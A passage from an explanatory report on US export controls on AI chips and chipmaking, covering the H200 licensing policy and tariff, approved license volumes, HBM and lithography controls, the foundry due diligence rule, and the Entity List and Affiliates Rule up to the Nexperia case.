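The count goes back to the first commercial shipment in the United States, so past American sales allowed a large volume of exports on the day the rule took effect. The cap will stop growing when American customers switch to newer chips. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that opposes the policy, estimates a starting cap of 900,000 H200-equivalents for Nvidia and AMD together, rising at first by about 150,000 a quarter and then leveling off. The starting figure draws on an analysis by Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS.

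### Screening, testing and the tariff

The exporter must confirm that the chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons uses and that no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and procedures for checking its own customers.

Many of the likely buyers rent out computing, so the conditions also cover how the chips are used after delivery. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give military users access to the resulting models. Morgan Lewis calls the remote access conditions "a significant departure" from BIS's longstanding position that renting out computing is not in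 itself an export. BIS therefore extended its supervision to new uses in the same rule that loosened its policy on sales.

The independent laboratory that checks each shipment doesn't have to test every chip, but it chooses the sample itself. It must do the testing in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters who use it then can't get case-by-case review until they find another laboratory.

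Testing in the United States also gives the government a way to collect Trump's 25 percent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring the chips into the United States for testing before it can send them to China. On 14 January the White House announced a 25 percent tariff on imported chips in this performance range, using a law that permits tariffs on national security grounds. Morgan Lewis lists exemptions for chips bound for American data centers, research, startups, public agencies and repairs, among other uses. The tariff therefore applies mostly to chips bound for customers abroad.

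This is formally a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. IAPS doubts that it would survive a court challenge, but notes that Nvidia and AMD benefit from it and are unlikely to sue. IAPS estimates that it could raise at most about $6.75 billion, based on a 25 percent tariff on 900,000 chips at $30,000 each.

### What BIS approved and what reached China

License applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish the license records for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests to sell 3.4 million chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000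 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

BIS thus approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for. Companies had asked for nearly four times the starting cap that IAPS estimated, so even this share came close to filling it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

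The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this "calls into question" whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the licenses for national security. His criticism is reasonable, but Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The Pentagon's list is also separate from the export rules' definition of a military user, so a company can be on the list and still qualify for a license. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible fronts for chip smuggling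 in its sales to Chinese companies.

The records show only permission to ship chips to these companies, although McGuire described the chips as "shipped." For most of the year, deliveries were far smaller than the amounts permitted. Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200 and that none had received any. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

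Beijing accounts for much of the gap. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it began to let some chips in during August, under its own import licenses, which it grants case by case. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent took the first deliveries. But most of the chips that US licenses covered had to stay outside the mainland in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Chips in a warehouse there have cleared US export controls but not China's import controls.

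By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. For the quarter that ended on 25 October, the company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

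Nvidia's August forecast assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers, so even $2.4 billion was more than the company had planned for. That was about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. The tariff on those sales would have been roughly $600 million if Nvidia declared the chips at their sale price.

On 17 November Kress, by now interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". BIS hadn't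 withdrawn the January policy. This was the second time that an American chip mostly wasn't going to China even though it could legally be sold there under license.

### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has argued that if American companies can't sell even their older chips in China, Huawei will take the market. Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips are slow to switch, and the sales help pay for Nvidia's next designs. Sacks also wanted the president to keep control of the terms. When Mast proposed a bill to restrict chip exports, Sacks endorsed a post saying that it would make it harder for Trump to position the United States against China.

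Huang made a similar case in an April 2026 interview, saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). BIS wrote that it was acting to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

Beijing's rationing of American chips lends some support to this argument but also limits its use. China would have less reason to ration them while its own companies are short of computing if American chips did nothing to hold back Chinese chipmakers. But the United States can't make Chinese companies dependent on chips that their government won't let them import, and ten thousand H200s are too few to tie a company the size of Tencent to Nvidia.

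### The case against

IAPS objects mainly to the quantity. It cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that China can make the equivalent of between 227,400 and 606,400 Hopper chips a year, and concludes that 900,000 H200s would match about two years of Chinese production. The estimates actually imply a range of about a year and a half to four years, but even the low end is a large addition. IAPS also refers to giving China "millions" of chips, which exceeds its own estimate of the cap. If the cap grew by 150,000 chips a quarter, it would take nearly two years to reach two million, and IAPS expects it to level off.

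Its other objection is that BIS can't check the promises. Only the exporter and its suppliers know whether a sale to China has displaced an American order, and the exporter wants the sale. An American customer may complain if its order is late, but a foundry has no such reason to report how it divides its capacity. Once the chips are in China, BIS can't switch them off and has little chance of noticing if a buyer copies model weights to someone else. It could threaten to refuse future licenses, but a company that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips may not need more. This objection is the more persuasive of the two because it doesn't depend on disputed estimates of Chinese production. Under a presumption of denial, BIS mostly has to watch for smuggling, but the January policy also requires it to monitor the conduct of companies in a country where its powers are weak.

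Lawmakers raised the military risk as soon as the rule came out. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), Mast said at a hearing that week that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely. The expert witnesses didn't think China was about to take the lead, but they too warned that more American chips would help its AI and its armed forces. Deliveries in 2026 have been too small to show whether that warning or the supporters' hopes are right.

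### A lower fence, and a different aim

The January rule is better described as lowering the fence than as narrowing the yard. The chips are still on the control list even though companies can now sell them, and BIS could go back to refusing applications without changing the list. The rule also eases only direct sales to China, and it adds conditions on remote users and model weights that were unnecessary when BIS simply refused applications.

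The change in purpose may matter more. Sullivan had wanted "as large of a lead as possible". BIS wrote that the conditions of January 2026 were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", which would allow China to come very close. The license terms also bring in revenue and give American customers priority, and the H200 decision followed a meeting between the two presidents. Military risk is still a ground for refusing a license, but there are now also commercial and diplomatic reasons to grant one.

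## Chipmaking equipment, memory and foundries

The thresholds and license terms hold China back only while it has to import its AI chips, so the October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the means of making chips as well as the chips. BIS reasoned in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that exceeding the 2022 limits is "extremely challenging" without American technology, software and tools, so controlling these would also limit China's own production.

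This reasoning has no obvious stopping point. A chip factory needs machines, the machines need parts and repairs, and an AI chip also needs memory and a company to package it. BIS has since added controls at each of these points. The AI chip controls depend on how fast a chip is, but BIS had to base the factory controls on how advanced the manufacturing process is, so they also cover factories that make phone processors or storage chips but no AI chips.

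### What counts as an advanced factory

In October 2022, BIS treated a factory in China as advanced if it made any of these products:

| Type of chip | October 2022 limit | When leading makers reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (does the calculations) | 16/14-nanometer process or below, or non-planar transistors | About 2014 |
| DRAM (working memory) | 18-nanometer half-pitch or below | About 2016 |
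| NAND (long-term storage) | 128 layers or more | About 2019 |

Process names such as "14 nanometer" are industry labels for generations of technology and don't measure any particular part of the chip. The half-pitch of a memory chip is half the distance between its repeating lines. NAND makers stack storage cells vertically, so they count layers instead.

An exporter needed a license for any item subject to the EAR, even a pump or a valve, if it knew that the item would help make chips at such a factory. If it didn't know how advanced the factory was, it still needed a license for chipmaking tools, materials, software and technology.

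BIS also restricted the activities of "US persons", who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They needed a license to ship items to an advanced Chinese factory, arrange the shipment or service the equipment, even if the EAR didn't cover the items. An American engineer at a Dutch company could therefore need US permission to repair a Dutch machine in Wuhan. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, told its American staff within days to stop serving customers in China. A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied and partner countries. It also extended the equipment controls from China to the rest of Country Group D:5.

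### The Dutch and Japanese controls

American companies make many of the most important chipmaking tools, but not the leading lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns.

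The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal agreement on lithography tools in January 2023 and never published its details. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's newer immersion machines in September. The United States also wanted to cover two older models, so from November 2023 it applied its own rules to those machines when they were bound for advanced factories, no matter how little American content they had. The Dutch government took over licensing these models in September 2024.

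The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that the Dutch delay gave Chinese companies two years to stockpile. The 2023 US rule narrowed that gap, but a Chinese company could still buy the older machines by saying it would use them for less advanced chips.

### Korean factories in China

The factory limits also covered plants in China owned by companies from South Korea, an American ally. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. These plants produce a large share of both companies' memory chips.

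BIS gave the two companies a one-year authorization in October 2022. In October 2023 it made their plants "validated end users", which could receive approved equipment indefinitely without separate licenses. In August 2025 it announced that this status would end on 31 December. BIS said it would license what the plants needed to keep running but not expansion or technology upgrades, and that it expected about 1,000 more license applications a year. Shortly before the deadline it gave both companies annual approvals for 2026.

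The Korean companies now need Washington's permission each year to run plants they already own in China. The security case is that equipment there may be hard to get back in a crisis, and that local engineers learn from working with it. But BIS also gave a commercial reason, saying that the old arrangement had put American companies at a competitive disadvantage.

### The additions of December 2024

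In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools, according to an agency presentation. It also controlled software that helps factories get more out of older machines, and clarified how the controls apply to the digital keys that unlock software. A month later, it extended the controls to equipment, software and technology for improving the resolution and alignment of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines.

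Two new foreign direct product rules extended the controls to tools made abroad. The first covers equipment bound for any D:5 country or Macau. It can apply to a tool merely because the tool contains a chip made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. The second covers a wider range of goods, but only for factories that BIS has marked with "footnote 5" on the Entity List, of which there were initially 16. In January 2025, BIS extended the second rule to any factory that makes advanced logic or DRAM, whether or not it is listed.

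BIS exempted tools exported from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, but not those from South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption gave other governments a reason to adopt their own controls, since their companies would otherwise have to follow American ones.

The stated purpose had also grown. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes that the December rules aimed to slow China's progress in advanced AI and hinder its efforts to build its own chip industry. Sullivan had promised controls on technology that could "tilt the military balance". A country's whole chip industry is a much larger target, even if the aim is to stop that industry from supplying the military.

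### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip needs fast memory beside it. Manufacturers make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking DRAM chips and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. Almost all of it came from SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. Chinese AI chip designers depended on these companies, so BIS could use a control on HBM to limit Chinese chips that it could not regulate directly.

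BIS put HBM under ECCN 3A090.c, with one test:

- Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimeters

The controls cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. An HBM2 stack, a design from the 2010s, has a density of about 2.8 (roughly 256 gigabytes per second over 92 square millimeters), and an HBM3 stack has a density of about 6.8 (roughly 819 over 121). The memory chips on an ordinary graphics card have a density of about 0.4. BIS said that all HBM then in production exceeded the limit, so it serves more to define HBM than to separate stronger products from weaker ones. A license exception covers stacks below 3.3, with conditions on who buys and packages them, but it excludes nearly everything newer than HBM2.

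The HBM control doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. That memory follows the processor's rules instead. A Chinese company therefore can't freely buy six HBM stacks for its own chip, but since January 2026 it may be able to get a license for an H200, which contains six. This arrangement fits David Sacks's aim of selling American chips while holding back Chinese competitors, but it does less to limit China's total computing power. Some critics argue that the memory controls backfired.

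BIS also changed its definition of an advanced DRAM factory. In December 2024 it replaced "18-nanometer half-pitch" with two limits from an industry roadmap: a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. Six weeks later, BIS concluded that the roadmap described a theoretical chip and didn't match what factories made. It changed the limits to 0.0026 and 0.20, and added chips with more than 3,000 vertical connections, the kind that manufacturers stack to make HBM.

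A 16-gigabit DRAM chip exceeded the December density limit if it was smaller than about 56 square millimeters, and the January correction raised that threshold to 80. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was by then selling one of about 67 square millimeters, which exceeded only the January limit. BIS presented the new numbers as what it had always meant by 18 nanometers, but it acknowledged that they covered factories the December definition had missed.

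### What older lithography machines can still do

Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips without EUV by printing a layer in several passes on an immersion machine, with each pass adding part of the pattern. SMIC, China's largest foundry, sold 7-nanometer chips made this way in 2022. The method takes more time and creates more defects than EUV. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometer process costs 40 to 50 percent more than that of TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, and that as few as 20 percent of the chips work.

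The institute also estimates how much China could make. ASML shipped 129 of the relevant immersion machines worldwide in 2024, and Chinese buyers took about 70 percent of immersion sales, or roughly 90 machines. Each can make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer a year. The institute concludes that these machines alone could support "several million" 7-nanometer-class wafers a year, and that China's whole fleet could almost certainly print the 1.6 million AI dies that Huawei wanted for 2026. (A die is the piece of silicon that goes into a finished chip.)

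The first figure is an upper limit. Ninety machines making 2.4 million passes each would make 216 million passes, enough for about 5 million wafers if each wafer needs around 40 passes on this kind of machine. But no machine runs continuously, and many of these machines print ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

Even so, Huawei probably needs only a small part of the fleet. About 80 large AI dies fit on a wafer, so a 20 percent yield gives 16 good ones, and 1.6 million dies would take 100,000 wafers. That is 2 percent of the maximum output of the machines bought in 2024. If Huawei still can't make enough chips, a shortage of lithography machines is probably not the cause. Other tools, low yields or a lack of HBM could be limiting production instead. The institute itself names memory and packaging as bottlenecks, and puts China's output at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led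 industry.

This weakens the case for stopping new sales, because China may already have enough machines for Huawei's plans. It better supports restricting servicing, since the machines need specialized maintenance about every six months and ASML often provides it. The proposed MATCH Act would ban both. Either ban would also affect factories that make only ordinary chips, because the same machine can print advanced chips as well and the seller can't be sure how the buyer will use it.

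### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Huawei didn't make most of its recent AI chips on these machines. The American Enterprise Institute reports that Huawei shipped 800,000 Ascend AI accelerators in 2025, and that most of them contained silicon from a stock of TSMC-made wafers.

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and from September 2020 the foreign direct product rule barred foundries such as TSMC from using American tools to make Huawei's chip designs without a license. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS then sent TSMC an is-informed letter that stopped shipments of certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. It added Sophgo to the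 Entity List in January 2025.

Researchers estimate that 2 to 3 million dies were diverted to Huawei, enough for 1 to 1.5 million Ascend 910C accelerators, which use two dies each. The institute says Huawei imported the wafers before US sanctions took effect, but the 2020 restrictions were already in force when TSMC was supplying Sophgo. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

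A foundry may find it hard to detect such an order. BIS notes that contracts may forbid the foundry to analyze the design file it receives, and that performance is hard to judge from a design anyway. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits of 3A090.

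### The foundry due diligence rule, step by step

Before the January 2025 rule, foundries largely relied on a customer's word that a chip was not controlled. They must now presume that it is controlled unless a source that BIS trusts shows otherwise.

A foundry that makes a logic chip at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centers. A packaging company must presume the same. A chip made this way for a phone, a car or a network switch therefore starts with the same classification as Nvidia's H100.

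The foundry or packager can then overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

| Who vouches for the chip | Condition | For designers in restricted countries since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | BIS has approved it, or it qualifies as "authorized" | Open, but only if the designer qualifies |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside D:5 and Macau, and the transistor count is low enough | Closed |
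| A packaging company | BIS has approved it, and the transistor count is low enough | Closed |

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, and 24 packaging companies. A designer counts as "authorized" if it is based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no parent company in D:5 or Macau, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS every quarter. BIS meant this status to be temporary. Designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for approval, but BIS extended the deadline to 31 December 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). After that date, a designer counts as authorized for only 180 days after it applies.

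On the other two routes, the finished package must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation of the rule doesn't mention 2028. BIS thus planned to loosen this limit as chips improve, but did not plan the same for the TPP thresholds.

The foundry calculates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number that the process can fit into a square millimeter. A 7-nanometer process fits about 90 million, so the 30 billion limit corresponds to a die of about 330 square millimeters. Huawei's Ascend dies are much larger, so an order for them would have failed the test whatever Sophgo said about their performance. At 16 nanometers, the limit corresponds to more than 1,000 square millimeters, which is too large for standard equipment to print as one die.

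A low transistor count removes the presumption that a chip falls under 3A090.a, but the chip may still be covered. A 300-square-millimeter chip at 7 nanometers has about 27 billion transistors by this method, but with a TPP of 1,800 it would still exceed the performance density limit for 3A090.a. BIS chose the transistor count as a crude substitute for performance because a foundry or packager can check it.

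The rule affects many companies that don't make AI chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies by a former TSMC lawyer and a trade specialist, points out that BIS could deny an export of a harmless 16-nanometer chip because nobody suitable had vouched for it. It also cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders packaged in China, even those packaged by approved companies. However, BIS says that designers in Taiwan and the allied countries, who provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue, could continue without licenses if they met the reporting rules.

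### The routes closed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule stopped some designers from relying on a foundry's or packager's transistor count. According to 이형두 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, this affects designers located in, or with a parent company in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or the five countries that the rule added to the chip controls, including Singapore and Brazil. These designers can now overcome the presumption only by qualifying as designers.

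이형두 describes the evasion that the change is meant to stop. A Chinese investor sets up a company in Southeast Asia, divides an AI processor into chips below the transistor limit, and orders them from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan. An approved packager could truthfully report a low transistor count for each chip. BIS had tried to prevent a similar evasion in 2023 with the performance density test, but that test works only if the foundry knows how fast the chip is.

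The change affects designers in China most, because BIS doesn't allow companies headquartered there to become approved or authorized. In 2025, the phone maker Xiaomi introduced a phone processor with 19 billion transistors, which TSMC makes at 3 nanometers. Under the original rule, TSMC or an approved packager could vouch that such a chip was below the limit. If the amendment works as 이형두 describes, neither can do so now, and the foundry would have to treat a new phone processor like it as a data-center AI chip and apply for a license.

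That goes well beyond the Sophgo case, since Huawei's dies would have failed the transistor test anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries when they use advanced chip production elsewhere. The bureau doesn't limit that aim to companies that want AI chips.

Designers in Singapore or Brazil can still apply for approval, but until they get it, even a simple 12-nanometer chip may need a license. Smaller designers without approval had relied most on the routes that BIS closed, and 이형두 expects Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies to suffer too. Taiwan is preparing to enforce more of these restrictions itself. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reports that the economics ministry plans to align Taiwan's export rules with the US foreign direct product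 rule under a trade agreement with Washington.

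## Restricted companies: the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule

BIS only has to name a company to restrict it through the Entity List, and the restriction can then cover anything the company buys from the United States. Controls on a chip or a tool, by contrast, require BIS to describe the item by its speed, density or some other property.

If a listed Chinese chipmaker orders office chairs from a factory in Ohio, the factory needs a license to sell them. No ECCN describes office chairs, but the EAR cover nearly everything in the United States. BIS can limit a listing to certain items but in practice doesn't, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. BIS also reviews license applications for most listed Chinese companies with a presumption of denial.

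The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) has written that the Entity List "backstops" the controls on sensitive technology that already apply to all of China. A listing therefore mostly adds restrictions on less sensitive items, such as ordinary chips, spare parts, software and office chairs.

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which companies go on the Entity List. It needs "specific and articulable facts" indicating that a company has acted, or might act, against US security or foreign policy interests. The committee can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote (BIS, Federal Register, 2025).

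### Footnotes for foreign-made goods

Being on the Entity List does little by itself to stop a company from buying goods made abroad without American parts. For some companies, BIS also restricts these purchases by adding a footnote to their entries that applies a version of the foreign direct product rule.

| Footnote | Whom BIS marks with it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huawei and its affiliates | Foundries abroad need a license to use US technology or tools to make Huawei's chips |
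| 3 | Military buyers and their suppliers connected with Russia or Belarus | Many goods made abroad with US technology need a license |
| 4 | Chinese supercomputing organizations and AI chip designers | Chips and other electronics made abroad with US technology need a license |
| 5 | Organizations involved in making advanced chips in China | Chipmaking tools made abroad need a license, with exemptions for some allied countries |

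In October 2023, BIS added the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads to the Entity List with a footnote 4 designation. Since then, a Taiwanese foundry has needed a US license to make chips for either company, even chips that fall below the performance thresholds in 3A090.

### How many Chinese companies are listed

The Entity List began in February 1997 as a measure against nuclear proliferation, with four entries. Albertson and colleagues count 1,097 Chinese entries out of 3,313 in January 2026, slightly more than Russia has. Before 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese companies in a year. Since then it has averaged 140 a year, including 204 in 2020, 183 in 2023 and 308 in 2024.

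Other counts differ because some entries are addresses, and some companies have addresses in several places. The MITRE study also counts 1,227 entries with an address in China in a government screening database. *Tightening the Noose on Export and Licensing Restrictions*, a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, put the Chinese total at 714 out of 2,655 in May 2024, or 27 percent of the list. China's share has since risen to 33 percent.

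MUFG attributed 305 of the Chinese additions to the first Trump administration and 319 to Biden's up to that point. So the growth began before Sullivan adopted "small yard, high fence", and the policy didn't slow it. The 491 Chinese additions in 2023 and 2024 equal about 45 percent of the entries in place in January 2026.

### What BIS lists them for

Not all of this growth concerns AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also listed Chinese companies for helping to build military outposts in the South China Sea, for supplying Iran and Russia, and, according to one of its releases, for enabling the surveillance and detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The list doesn't sort its entries by technology, so it gives no firm figure for the share tied to chips, AI or supercomputing, though individual batches of additions give some idea.

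In December 2024, BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List, almost all of them Chinese, and modified 14 existing entries. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security Announces Two New Rules* connects all of them with making advanced chips. That batch was a little under half of the year's record number of Chinese additions. It included toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies, so by then BIS was listing much of a supply chain as well as the companies at the end of it.

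In March 2025, BIS added another 80 entities from China, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa, Iran, Taiwan and elsewhere. It announced the batch under the title *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), but the batch also included a South African flying school that BIS linked to the training of Chinese military pilots. The AI targets included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, and six subsidiaries of Inspur, a large server maker that BIS had listed two years earlier. During those two years, exporters could sell the subsidiaries many goods that they couldn't sell the parent.

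Listing seems to hurt the companies named. Albertson and colleagues compared changes at Chinese companies after BIS listed them with changes at similar companies that it had not listed, or had not yet listed. They estimate that listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. Measures of solvency barely changed, and most of the listed companies survived.

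These large effects come from a small sample. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed companies had enough financial data to study, and the database favors big, internationally connected ones. The data also don't show whether companies moved business into new affiliates. If a listed company hands its contracts to an unlisted sister company, its own revenue falls and the study counts the fall as damage, so some of the 58 percent could be evasion.

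### The Affiliates Rule, step by step

Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches, which are legally part of it, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. This was called the "legally distinct" test. To restrict a subsidiary, BIS had to find it and list it by name. BIS said that companies could get around this by creating new subsidiaries, and that it was spending a lot of effort tracking them.

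SMIC, the Chinese chip foundry, illustrates the gap left by listing subsidiaries individually. BIS listed SMIC and ten of its subsidiaries in December 2020 and added two more in 2024. But The Wire China, a business magazine, found that several of SMIC's largest subsidiaries had never been listed. Two of these, with combined registered capital of $10.5 billion, were incorporated after the first listing. That timing doesn't prove evasion, because a growing chipmaker may set up a new company for each new factory anyway.

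The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by one or more of them, directly or indirectly. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury, which has long used it for financial sanctions. The rule also covered companies owned by listed military end users and by certain people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

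BIS gave an example with four companies:

1. Company A is on the Entity List. It needs a license for everything and faces a presumption of denial. It owns 35 percent of Company C.
2. Company B is also listed, but on milder terms. It owns 15 percent of Company C.
3. The two stakes add up to 50 percent, so Company C is restricted, although neither owner controls it alone. The stricter terms apply, which are A's. They would still apply if A held the 15 percent and B the 35.
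4. Company C owns half of Company D. Because C is restricted, D is restricted too.

Exporters don't multiply ownership percentages down the chain. Through C, A has an economic interest of 17.5 percent in D, and B has 7.5 percent. These listed companies together hold a quarter of D, but D faces the same restrictions as A.

If B owned 14 percent of C, the total would be 49 percent and C would not be restricted automatically. An exporter would still have to treat the large minority stakes as a warning sign and investigate them. If the exporter knew that a listed company owned part of C but not how much, it would have to find out, apply for a license or find an applicable license exception. BIS can penalize exporters even for honest mistakes. Before the rule, an exporter could search a government database for the customer's name. Under the rule, that database was no longer complete, and the exporter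 had to investigate who owned the customer.

Footnotes also passed from owners to the companies they owned. In a second BIS example, a company with footnote 3 owns 35 percent of another company, and a company with footnote 1 owns 15 percent of it. The foreign direct product rules for both footnotes then apply to the company they own. A subsidiary could ask the committee to exclude it. BIS also allowed some transactions until 28 November.

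### Twenty thousand companies, 245 applications

WireScreen, a company that sells ownership data, calculated that the rule reached more than 20,000 Chinese subsidiaries and indirectly owned companies, or about fifteen for each of the roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the list at the time. WireScreen benefits when exporters need ownership data, but the figure is plausible for large groups. The Wire China, its sister company, traced more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries of Huawei and SMIC alone that the rule could affect. The research firm Kharon found hundreds of affiliates of listed companies outside China, in hubs such as the European Union and Britain, according to The Sun Malaysia's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*.

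When BIS later suspended the rule, it estimated that exporters would file only 245 fewer license applications in a year, or about one for every 80 companies WireScreen identified. Many of the subsidiaries probably buy little from the United States. Others buy a lot, but their suppliers would rather drop them than apply for a license that BIS would presumably refuse. The number of applications is therefore a poor measure of how much trade the rule would have stopped.

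The rule changed little for AI chips, since exporters already needed a license to supply subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. It mainly affected other goods. The Sun Malaysia reported that the rule was likely to affect the aircraft and medical equipment industries, as well as factories that make older chips.

BIS described the rule as a way to stop listed companies from getting around restrictions. That rationale is fair for a wholly owned subsidiary, because the parent can tell it to hand over the goods, but it is harder to defend for a company like D in the example. The committee needs specific facts about a company to list it, whereas the Affiliates Rule restricts thousands of companies based on ownership alone and leaves them to argue for an exemption.

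### Nexperia

The rule's first big test was Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen. It makes diodes and transistors, which are among the simplest chips in the industry. They cost a few cents each, and carmakers use them by the billion. Nexperia's owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS listed in the December 2024 batch for helping China to acquire foreign chipmakers. Wingtech's listing didn't affect Nexperia until the Affiliates Rule replaced the old test.

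On 30 September 2025, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister used a law from 1952 to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The minister said he feared that Nexperia's technology and production were leaving Europe, and the government denied acting on American orders. But court records showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to win an exemption from the coming rule.

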